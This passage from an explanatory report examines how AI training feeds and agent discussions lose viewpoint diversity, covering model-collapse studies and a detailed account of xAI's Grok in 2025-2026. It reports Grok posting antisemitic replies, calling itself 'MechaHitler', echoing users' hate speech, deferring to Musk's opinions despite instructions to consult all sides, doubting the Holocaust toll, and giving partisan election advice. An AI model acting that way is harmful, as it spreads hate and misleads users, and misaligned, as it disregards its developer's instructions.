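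Ordinary tests would have missed most of this. When the researchers asked the same kinds of agents directly whether they agreed with a political statement, most answered in line with their assigned role. Only Gemma 1.1 and GPT-3.5 showed a liberal leaning. Someone who checked for bias only before a discussion could conclude that the agents reliably represented both sides, even if one side's views later disappeared.

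An older study, *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), provides evidence that the underlying model's views cause shifts in the agents' opinions. Republican agents became more moderate when they talked to other Republicans, which brought them closer to the model's views. When the researchers trained the model further to change those views, the agents' behaviour in debates changed in the same direction.

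Adding a neutral agent to a debate can also make partisan agents more extreme. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), two agents from the same party rarely became more extreme when they talked alone. When a neutral agent joined them, two Republicans hardened their attitudes on illegal immigration, and two Democrats hardened theirs on abortion and gun violence. In the strongest case, the neutral agent moved away from neutrality along with them. The effect appeared in only some of the debates, where the neutral agent gave the partisans someone to persuade instead of moderating them.

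## Models retrained on feeds that contain model-written text

In Wan and colleagues' group discussions, agents could not recover a fact once it had dropped out of every post. Developers can lose information in much the same way when they train a new model on text that earlier models wrote. The information is then missing from the new model's weights. This can happen by accident, because language models now write some of the web text that developers collect. A diversity rule for such feeds might require varied content, a minimum share of human writing, or text from several models.

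### How a rare view disappears

Suppose a feed contains 100 posts about tax. Sixty favour a tax cut, 38 favour higher taxes, and two favour replacing income tax with a tax on land. A model learns these proportions exactly and writes 100 posts, and a second model learns only from those. On average, two of the new posts will favour a land tax, but the number varies by chance, and the probability that there are none is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If there are none, the second model gives that view a probability of zero and never writes a post in favour of it, so no later model in the chain can learn it.

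The land tax has about an even chance of disappearing within five generations, even though the process isn't biased against it. Its average share over many such chains stays at 2%, because in some of them it becomes more common by chance. But every chain eventually ends with a single view, which is the land tax in only 2% of cases.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this process model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses rare content. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and is often much less varied. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two sources of error besides chance in sampling: a model may be too simple to represent its data, and training may fail to find the best fit. These two errors can add false content as well as remove true content.

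Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement for that text, trained the next model on the replacement, and so on. When they gave the fifth generation a passage about medieval church towers, it continued with text about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

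### Adding model-written text to human text

Both the tax example and the harsher version of that experiment assume that developers throw away all earlier data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, object that nobody deletes the internet after training a model. They also found eight different definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. For example, when an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off, one team called this collapse and another cited the same graph as evidence that collapse had not happened.

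*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that error no longer grows without limit if model-written text is added to human text instead of replacing it. In the tax example, nine more batches of 100 posts would bring the pool to 1,000. Support for a land tax could shrink to 0.2% of the pool, but it couldn't vanish because the two human posts for it would still be there.

Schaeffer and colleagues add that total collapse would be extremely slow. Even when each generation replaces the last, the expected time until only one view remains is proportional to the number of posts multiplied by the entropy of the original views. If the posts are split evenly between two views, that is about 140 generations for 100 posts and about 1.4 million for a million posts. However, a view that appears in only two posts has about an even chance of disappearing within five generations, whether there are 98 other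 posts or a billion.

The reassuring results about accumulating data concern average error, which can stay low while rare content disappears. Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic rise in error, but they do expect models to lose some rare content, and say it is unclear how much or how quickly. For a diversity rule, this loss is a more relevant kind of collapse than a rise in average error.

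Researchers also disagree about how much human text is needed. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small fixed shares are not enough and that earlier work implied too low a figure. In the tax example, suppose ten of each generation's 100 posts are new human ones. Those ten have an 18% chance of including a post for a land tax, so the view can return after disappearing, but it would still be missing from nearly half of the generations. The new posts must also be independent of the models, as the lock-in model implies.

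### Variety of meaning and variety of wording

In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) examined which kinds of human text lessen or worsen this damage. Their procedure adds text to a pool without deleting any.

1. A small base model trains on 8,000 human texts, such as Reddit posts.
2. It writes new texts, which go into the pool together with newly sampled human texts, 4,000 in all.
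3. A new base model trains on 4,000 texts from the pool and writes the next batch.
4. The cycle continues until there have been 20 generations.

Each generation started from one of four base models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. On a large set of tweets, the models barely changed when they wrote one-sixteenth of the new texts. Quality and variety fell further when they wrote an eighth or a quarter, and the losses levelled off when they wrote about half.

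The losses depended heavily on the source of the human text. Models retrained on one collection of Reddit posts lost both quality and variety, whereas those retrained on another, drawn from 50 high-quality forums, lost little. With Wikipedia text, the losses were unexpectedly largest at intermediate shares of model-written text. Kovač and colleagues suggest that models learn more readily from text that matches their existing tendencies. In an even mixture, they would then learn little from the human half and mainly from the model-written half, which is less text than the full mixture. A toy numerical simulation reproduced this pattern, but only when the human data did not already match the model's tendencies. If this explanation is right, adding human text could sometimes help less than its share of the feed suggests.

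To find out which properties mattered, they extracted 800 clusters of similar texts, 200 from each of four datasets (one from Twitter, two from Reddit and one from Wikipedia). They ran every cluster through 20 generations twice, once with models writing an eighth of the new texts and once with models writing a quarter. They used regression to see which of six properties of the original cluster predicted losses in quality and in variety of meaning.

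Two of the properties were variety of wording and variety of meaning. "Cut taxes now", "Lower the burden on earners" and "Let workers keep their pay" have varied wording but similar meanings. "The council should fund roads" and "The council should fund libraries" have similar wording but different meanings. The researchers measured variety of meaning by the average distance between the texts' embeddings, and based their measure of variety of wording on how many phrases the texts shared.

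Variety of wording was the most consistent predictor, statistically significant in 11 of 18 regressions and always associated with greater losses. The quality of the original text was significant in seven and always associated with smaller losses. Variety of meaning was also associated with smaller losses, but it was significant in only five. In the combined data, variety of meaning predicted smaller losses in quality but had no clear relationship with losses in variety. Chance alone would typically produce about one significant result in 18, so the pattern is probably real, though much weaker for meaning than for wording.

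A rule that measures variety by comparing words could therefore select the kind of text that degrades fastest. Ten paraphrases of one argument would score well, as would posts that each use unusual phrases. Measuring variety of meaning should work better, but it comes closer to measuring topic diversity than viewpoint diversity. Usman and Williamson found that such measures can fail to distinguish opposing posts.

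These are correlations, and the clusters differ in many ways at once, so changing a feed's wording might not change the outcome. Kovač and colleagues did vary quality directly, by dividing four of the datasets into groups with different quality scores. On the large set of tweets, the best group lost much quality only when models wrote a quarter of the new texts, while lower-quality groups did so at an eighth. On the two Reddit datasets, quality made no strong difference. Another language model assigned the scores, and its instructions associated high quality with complex topics and advanced vocabulary, so a plain post with an unusual opinion might score badly.

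### Little protection from one domain to another

Kovač and colleagues tested whether varied Wikipedia text also protects a model's writing in other areas. They repeated the experiment with 200 mixtures, each combining one cluster from Wikipedia, one from Reddit and one from Twitter. In every generation, they asked the model for equal numbers of Wikipedia paragraphs, Reddit posts and tweets, and measured the losses in each separately.

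Six properties in each of three domains gave 18 possible predictors, and the losses in quality and variety in each domain gave six outcomes. That makes 108 possible effects, 36 within a domain and 72 between domains. Of the effects within a domain, 18 (half) were statistically significant. Only three of those between domains were significant, about 4%, which is roughly what chance alone would produce.

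This is evidence against the idea that variety in one kind of text will protect variety in another. A developer who adds a wide range of encyclopedia articles may not make the model's social media posts any more varied. The experiment may overstate the separation, though, because each request included the kind of text to write, which helped the model keep the three apart. The experiment also did not test whether variety carries over between subjects on the same platform, for example from posts about housing to posts about tax. 200 mixtures may also be too few to detect weak effects.

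### Political leanings after repeated training

Losing variety can also shift a model's average opinion. Kovač and colleagues trained chains of models on tweets that US senators wrote in 2021. They made five datasets, in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tweets were left-wing and the rest right-wing. A language model scored the output from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right), with 50 as neutral.

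Strong leanings in either direction shrank, a moderate left leaning grew stronger, and a moderate right leaning reversed. All three results would follow if training pulled every dataset towards a single point slightly left of neutral. Suppose that point were 45 on a scale where 50 is neutral and lower numbers are further left. Data with an average of 48 would then move further left, data at 52 would cross to the left, and data at 20 or 80 would move towards the centre.

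This resembles the drift of conservative agents towards liberal positions in Coppolillo and colleagues' chatrooms, and the base-model prior is a plausible cause of both. If so, balancing the human tweets would not keep a model balanced, because the drift comes from the models that learn from them. The exact location of the point is less certain, because the scores came from a Llama model, and any leaning in that model may have shifted what it scored as neutral.

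The models still wrote about politics, but over the generations neutral tweets became more common and extreme ones rarer on both sides. The shares of moderate left and moderate right tweets stayed about the same. Someone who checked only the average leaning could see a move towards the centre and miss that the positions at either end had become rarer. Whether losing those positions is good depends on what they are, but a diversity rule is supposed to stop the loss from happening unnoticed.

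### Splitting the data between several models

The experiments described so far used one model per generation. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) examined whether several models trained on different data would degrade less. The researchers divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text, about 800,000 tokens, at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. They trained each copy on its share and had it write new text, then pooled and shuffled the new text and divided it equally among the copies again. They repeated this for ten rounds.

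They measured performance by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts real text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p_i)

where n is the number of tokens in the text and p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th one before seeing it. If a model gives two correct words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words each time. Lower is better.

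A single model did best at first because it had learned from all the data. It had the lowest average perplexity over the first three rounds with OPT-125m and the first two with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It then deteriorated quickly. Over the full ten rounds, a group of four did best with both OPT-125m and GPT-2. The group of 16 started badly because each model had seen only a sixteenth of the text, but it improved with time. The best number of models kept rising when the researchers continued to 20 rounds.

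To describe how varied a group is, Hodel and West use the effective number of models:

D = exp(−Σ w_m ln w_m)

where w_m is the share of model m. Four models with equal shares have a D of 4. If one of them has 70% and the others 10% each, D is only about 2.6. All shares were equal in the experiment, so D was simply the number of models.

Hodel and West attribute the benefit partly to the exchange of text. A model learns little from text that repeats what it already knows, but the same text may be informative for a model trained on different data. Giving each model a smaller share of the text also limits the damage once most of the text is bad. Further tests suggest that using more models is not enough. Adding an identical copy trained on the same data did not prevent the decline, while pairing OPT-125m with GPT-2 worked better than pairing two copies of either. This may explain why Kovač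 and colleagues saw the same pattern of losses whether they used one model per generation or as many as 20, since those models all learned from one pool.

In another variant, the researchers replaced 10% of the model-written text in each round with original Wikipedia text. This lowered perplexity, especially for the single model, which narrowed the gap between the groups. But the best number of models rose over time almost as before, so variety between models was still needed even with a minimum share of human text. With larger models of about 350 million parameters, the best number over ten rounds rose from 4 to 16, the most tested. Even those models are thousands of times smaller than today's best, so the exact numbers are unlikely to carry over.

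Perplexity is also a poor measure of whether a rare view survives. If a model nearly forgets a rare fact, so that its probability for one word in every thousand falls from 0.1 to 0.001, its perplexity rises by less than half a percent. Hodel and West also split the text at random, so none of their models specialised in a viewpoint. The experiment shows that variety between models can slow a general decline, but not that it preserves minority opinions.

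### How exchange makes models more alike

The exchange of text that helps these models also makes them more similar. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, analyse networks in which each model has its own human data and also learns from other models' output. If the links are symmetrical and each model reproduces its training mixture accurately, then

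V_models ≤ V_data / (1 + λμ)²

V_data measures how much the models' human data differ, and V_models measures how much their outputs differ once the network has settled. λ is the amount of model-written text per unit of human text, and μ measures how well connected the network is.

If every model learns equally from the output of all of them, μ is 1. With half of the training text written by models, λ is also 1, and the outputs keep at most a quarter of the variation in the human data. With 90% model-written text, λ is 9, and the outputs keep at most 1%. Models that learn less from each other can preserve more of the variation. If two models each take 90% of their model-written text from themselves and 10% from each other, μ is 0.2, and at λ = 1 their outputs could keep up to 69%.

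Wei and colleagues tested the prediction with four image generators that had learned from different sets of pictures. One set showed cats and deer, for example, and another showed horses, ships and trucks. When the links between the generators were denser and stronger, their outputs generally became alike faster. Generators that learned only from their own output stayed different, but largely because that output had become unstable. A rule that rewards models for differing from one another could therefore reward errors that look like variety.

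*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) proves that, in the networks it studies, a model can learn entirely from another model's text without collapsing, as long as all its sources are stable. It collapses if it learns, directly or through other models, from a model that receives no stable data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a 2025 study by Schaffelder and Gatt found that a model became more fragile when its synthetic training text came from a few sources instead of many.

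### Models from different developers

A rule could require training text from five companies' models and still yield much less variety than five distinct models would. The formula for the effective number of models uses only their shares of the text, not how much they differ, so five nearly identical models with equal shares would score 5.

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, compared people's essays with essays by GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax models. The questions came from 195 debates in the *New York Times*, which had invited several writers to respond to each. Another language model extracted the main argument of each essay and judged which arguments substantially overlapped. Of the human writers' main arguments, 65.3% were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five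 models argued for keeping essential hygiene but giving up the pursuit of total sterility.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Kim and colleagues used one representative argument for each model, which leaves out the unusual arguments a model sometimes produces. The newspaper's editors also presumably chose contributors who would disagree. In longer essays from the *Boston Review*, the gap was smaller but still large: 78.6% of human arguments were unique, compared with 18.4% of the models'.

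Asking for variety helped. When the researchers told a model to write a set of essays with arguments as different as possible, 45% to 82% of its main arguments were unique within that set, depending on the model. But each model produced only 50% to 55% of the distinct arguments that people had made. All five models together produced 73.9%, including 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made but only 67.8% of those that one person had made.

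Many of the added arguments matched nothing the human writers had said. Some may be useful new ideas, but they don't replace the missing ones. A training feed made from these essays would look varied but still lack about a third of the arguments that only one person had made. Such single-person arguments are the ones most at risk in the tax example.

Kim and colleagues' results are compatible with Hodel and West's. Training a model on another model's text can help when the two have learned different things, as GPT-2 and OPT-125m evidently had. Today's leading models may gain less from one another's text on contested questions. Before relying on a rule about the number of models, a developer would need to compare the models' outputs on the questions that matter.

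### Popular posts and filters for quality

A feed can contain many viewpoints and still consist of poor material. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained four language models further on posts from X. They defined junk as posts with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no such reactions. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens. They then gave every model the same brief training in following instructions.

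The table shows how Llama 3 8B performed after training on different mixtures. Higher scores are better for science questions and long texts, and lower scores are better for risk.

| Share of junk | Science questions, with reasoning | Finding information in long texts | Risk score on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
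| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

At 20% junk there was almost no difference, but at 50% the model was clearly worse with long texts and much more willing to help with harmful requests. In most of its failures on the science questions, it skipped some or all of the reasoning. Even the control posts did some harm, since the original model had scored 77.2, 93.9 and 61.4.

A quota based on viewpoints would not prevent this, because it could be met with short, viral posts drawn equally from supporters and opponents of a tax cut. Xing and colleagues also report that less varied wording could not by itself explain the damage. The science score fell by 16.6 points when they selected posts only by popularity, compared with 10.0 points when they selected only by length. This is a particular problem for systems that learn from social media, because a feed ranked by engagement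 favours popular posts.

The damage was hard to undo. The researchers gave the model ten times as many instruction examples, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. It still scored 17.3 points below the original model on the science questions and 9 points below it on long texts. It made even more errors when they asked it to review its own failures, though feedback from a stronger model reduced the errors.

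These findings come from one platform and from models with at most 8 billion parameters. The junk and control posts also differed in ways other than popularity and length, such as subject and author. The tests measured ability and behaviour, so they don't show that junk makes a model's opinions more one-sided. But a model that skips steps in its reasoning is probably worse at weighing the opposing arguments that a diversity rule supplies.

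The effect also depends on how junk is defined. When junk instead meant posts that GPT-4o-mini identified as superficial or sensational, a feed of only these posts lowered the science score to 67.7. When better posts made up 20% of the feed, the score was 77.6, slightly higher than with no junk. A minimum share of good material may therefore be enough to prevent some kinds of harm, while popular posts may need an upper limit.

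Filters meant to remove bad posts may also remove rare content. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, prove that choosing model-written text by its resemblance to a narrow reference set speeds up the loss of variety. For example, if none of the reference articles mentions a land tax, the filter will tend to remove posts that do. Automatic judges of quality may have a similar effect. Kim and colleagues had six such judges compare essays that made common arguments with essays that made unique ones. All six favoured the common arguments, in 59% to 75% of debates, although one of these preferences could be due to chance.

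Qiao and colleagues reduced the loss by building the reference from several organisations' data, without requiring them to share the raw data. This applies a diversity rule to the filter instead of the feed.

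## Grok on X: a deployed assistant told to consult all sides

A company can add an instruction to a finished AI product in minutes, without the time and expense of changing the model's training data. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes Grok, a chatbot that reads other posts on X to answer users who tag it there. In July 2025, xAI told Grok to look for sources on all sides. Two days after the instruction appeared, Grok was posting praise for Hitler.

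### The wording and its date

A system prompt is the standing text that a developer puts before every conversation. xAI began publishing Grok's on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2025, after what the company called an unauthorised change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated answers. According to *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, xAI added new instructions to the prompt on July 6. If a question required analysis of current events, subjective claims or statistics, Grok had to "conduct a deep analysis finding diverse sources representing all parties" and assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. It also was not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

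*How Grok was Freed*, a blog post that copies part of the published file, shows that the prompt also included an instruction to run parallel searches "to find diverse viewpoints". Neither line specified how many sources to consult or a minimum share for any side.

In February, an earlier version of Grok's prompt had briefly given it nearly the opposite instruction, to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the change and blamed an employee who had not asked anyone for approval.

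### The antisemitic replies

Grok gave some of the offensive replies over the weekend, before xAI published the new lines. It told users that Jewish executives dominate Hollywood and that critics link this to "progressive ideologies" in films. The published prompt may not show everything that was running, but the new lines can't simply be blamed for those replies.

The worst posts came on Tuesday, July 8. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok took the name from a video-game villain and later called this satire. In another thread, Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reports that Grok's account said that evening that xAI was removing posts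 and had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it. The next day, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", as quoted by PolitiFact.

xAI gave a longer account late on Friday, July 11. As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports, the company apologised and said that outdated code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. A repost of the full statement, *groks instructies*, gives the times. The faulty update went live at about 11 pm Pacific time on Monday, July 7, and xAI switched Grok off on X at about 3:13 pm on Tuesday, some 16 hours later.

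The update had added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt. xAI says it experimented with removing parts of the text and traced the behaviour to three instructions: not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to reinforce any leanings users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech.

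The times fit what outsiders saw, but the diagnosis is harder to verify because the statement gives no results from the experiments. The programmer Simon Willison also found that the line about offending people isn't in the history of xAI's published prompts, so the published instructions were incomplete. The diagnosis also can't explain the Hollywood replies, because Grok posted them before the faulty update.

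### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on July 9. Within two days, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine and found that 54 of its 64 citations concerned Musk's views. The news site TechCrunch then saw the same behaviour on several other controversial topics. Grok 4 did not consult Musk about the best type of mango, according to The Decoder, an AI news site.

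Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked Grok which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict, collected 10 web pages and 19 posts, and answered "Israel". Its system prompt didn't mention Musk and instructed it to find sources representing "all parties/stakeholders" for controversial questions.

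Willison also shows another user's run, in which the model wrote in its reasoning that its guidelines suggested diverse sources. It then searched for Grok's own past statements on the conflict, gathered 40 web pages and answered "Palestine". The model had mentioned the instruction, but it looked for many pages about one opinion instead of pages with different opinions.

Grok's response also depended on how the question was worded. When Willison asked "who should one support" instead of "who do you support", Grok ran five searches and produced a table of arguments for each side. He guessed that asking for Grok's own opinion led it to search for its owner's. On July 15, after outsiders had established the behaviour, xAI gave a similar explanation, saying the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and so looked for what xAI or Musk had said.

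### Corrections

xAI says it deleted the outdated instructions and replayed the threads that had triggered the worst replies. It also edited the published prompt. The change copied in *How Grok was Freed* shortened a passage of seven lines to six. GitHub normally shows three unchanged lines on each side of an edit, so the deleted line must be the fourth, about politically incorrect claims. The line about sources from all parties comes just before it and stayed.

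*Grok will no longer call itself Hitler* reports that within days, xAI restored Grok's deleted permission to be politically incorrect. As The Decoder describes it, the revised prompt still told Grok to consult sources on all sides. It now also told Grok to treat X users' subjective views as biased too, and to prefer empirical evidence to anecdote.

xAI's July 15 corrections dealt with Grok 4. In a new line quoted by Willison (2025), xAI told the model that its answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. xAI also told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them, after Grok 4 Heavy, the $300-a-month version, gave its surname as Hitler. The model has no surname, so it had searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme.

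That last correction narrows the feed, probably rightly, because the pages about Grok's name were largely reports and jokes about Grok's own posts. Adding more of them would have given the model more copies of its own output, as in Qiu and colleagues' lock-in model.

### Why the instruction did not prevent the failures

The instruction about sources covered Grok's research and the outdated lines covered its replies, so it could obey both by researching every side of a question and then answering in the tone of an extremist thread. It could also skip the research, because the rule applied only to questions that required analysis, and Grok had to judge which ones did. A post inviting it to make an offensive joke might not qualify, but the thread was already in its context without any search.

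The outdated lines also told Grok not to provide links or citations, so readers of its replies couldn't have checked whether it had consulted several sides.

Much of the material was already skewed, because the people who tag Grok choose what it reads first, and they were not a cross-section of opinion. xAI reported "increased abusive usage" on July 8. The prompt's warning about the media may have tilted the balance further, since it didn't yet include a similar warning about X users. Suppose Grok finds six news commentaries and four posts on X. The posts supply 40% of the influence if Grok weights everything equally, and 57% if it halves the weight of the commentaries. In Nguyen's terms, xAI told Grok to seek more exposure and, in the next sentence of the prompt, gave it a reason to distrust some of what it would find.

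The instruction also included no measure of success, which would have been useful in the case Howard found. If all 54 citations about Musk count as one source and the other ten count as independent, the effective number of sources (the measure Hodel and West applied to models) is about 2.2, out of 64 citations. A program could calculate this before Grok replied, or reject any answer in which more than a fifth of the citations concerned one person. It would need to group pages by whose opinion they report, because counting websites would have missed the problem. In its statement, xAI says it tested Grok for truthfulness and behaviour before release, but it mentions no test of how much an answer depended on one source.

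This was not a controlled test of the instruction. xAI changed the prompt, the surrounding code and the model within a few days, and users changed what they asked as the story spread. Nobody published a comparison of Grok's answers to the same questions with and without the instruction. Grok might have behaved just as badly without it, or worse. The episode does show that the instruction was not enough to prevent this behavior, much like the soft guidance that agents ignored on Moltbook.

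### Later audits

The New York Times compared Grok's answers across several versions of its prompt. The Decoder reports that by July 11, 2025, answers to more than half of the newspaper's questions had moved to the right, especially those on government and the economy. Answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left.

In June 2026, the Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots. Grok 4.3 gave only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its answers, only right-leaning ones in 33%, and both sides in 27%, according to Schorr (2026), in *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. Google's Gemini gave both sides in 93%. The published percentages fit a test of about 30 questions, so Grok's left-leaning answers probably outnumbered its right-leaning ones by only two. Grok was therefore roughly balanced on average, but nearly three-quarters of its answers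 gave only one side. On transgender rights, it gave only right-leaning arguments, matching Musk's public position, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. A reader who asks only about that topic gets no benefit from an opposite slant on taxes.

A study of Japan's 2026 election makes the effect of reading X easier to isolate. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) gave imaginary voters' profiles to Grok 4.1 Fast with web search alone and with both web and X search. When X was available, it became the most-cited site, with roughly one in six of all links, but recommendations changed only slightly. Reiwa, a radical left party, gained the most, at 1.9 percentage points, and left-leaning parties together gained about two points. A new source can therefore become the most cited and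 barely change the answers. The small shift to the left may also be unexpected, since many Americans think of X as right-leaning.

The same study found a larger distortion in which sources the models could reach. When told that a voter held left-wing views, all five models in the main test converged on the Japanese Communist Party, although other parties held the same positions on the relevant issues. Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to major news outlets blocking AI systems while the party's website and newspaper remain open to them. The models also often mistook the party's newspaper for independent journalism. A model told to represent all parties still can't retrieve articles that publishers have blocked, and if it mislabels a party newspaper, it will misjudge how balanced its sources are.

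In October 2026, Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US races. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats in 97%. Grok cited X in 41% of answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative group, in 23%. It also cited nonpartisan sites. Grok was more likely than GPT to search for both candidates, but this didn't make its advice balanced, perhaps because conservative guides describe Democrats too.

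Parikh repeated 30 of the races with web search turned off. GPT still chose Democrats in 24 of them, which suggests that its leaning came mostly from its weights. Grok refused to choose in 27 and picked Democrats in three. Parikh concludes that Grok's searches and sources determined its recommendations. This test is the best evidence that a feed caused Grok's slant, but it is small. Grok stopped recommending Republicans without search, but three choices are too few to show which party it would pick if it had to choose.

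Convovo tested the models through a developer interface, and the consumer versions of both chatbots at first declined to answer the same question. Such tests also leave out what a product remembers about its user. In an audit of 160 ChatGPT users just before the November 2026 midterms, CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) found that turning memory on moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. The shift is small, and Grok may behave differently, but a test with a blank account would miss any such effect.

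Outsiders can see only part of Grok's instructions as of late 2026. According to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*, every request in Convovo's test carried about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could neither see nor remove. Those tokens could contain the 2025 instruction about sources, or one with the opposite effect. The audit therefore measures Grok's behaviour but can't show whether Grok was failing to follow a diversity rule or no longer had one.

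### False balance

Giving every side space can also make an assistant less accurate, because some disputes have a settled answer. In May 2025, before the instruction about all parties, Grok said it was "skeptical" that around six million Jews were murdered in the Holocaust, saying that numbers can be manipulated for political ends. The historical evidence for that figure is overwhelming. A feed split equally between historians and Holocaust deniers would make the same unfounded doubt look like one side of a reasonable debate. Reading one-sided texts shifts many models' stated beliefs, so the feed might also change what the assistant says it believes.

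A rule can require an assistant to look for opposing evidence without giving it equal weight. If 95 of 100 sound studies agree, a feed of 20 items could include one dissenting study rather than ten, which keeps the dissent available in case it turns out to be right. xAI moved in this direction when it revised Grok's prompt to favor empirical evidence over anecdote, but the prompt's warning about the media discounts opinions based on where they appear.

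Evidence can't settle every question, though. Andrew Hall of Stanford University, quoted in The Western Journal's *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal*, points out that most political questions require people to add their values to the facts. Studies can estimate how many jobs a tax cut would create but can't determine whether those jobs are worth the lost public services. On that second question, it's reasonable to give each side a roughly equal hearing.

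Somebody still has to decide whether a question is settled or contested, and that decision can bring the bias back. In March 2026, Musk promoted Grok 4.20 as the only AI that "doesn't equivocate" when asked whether America is on stolen land. It answered "No", and an xAI spokesperson told Fox News that the model gives "evidence-based answers". But the question combines facts about treaties and conquest with a judgment about what counts as theft. If a developer classifies such a question as settled, a rule that weights sources by evidence will not require its assistant to mention the other side.
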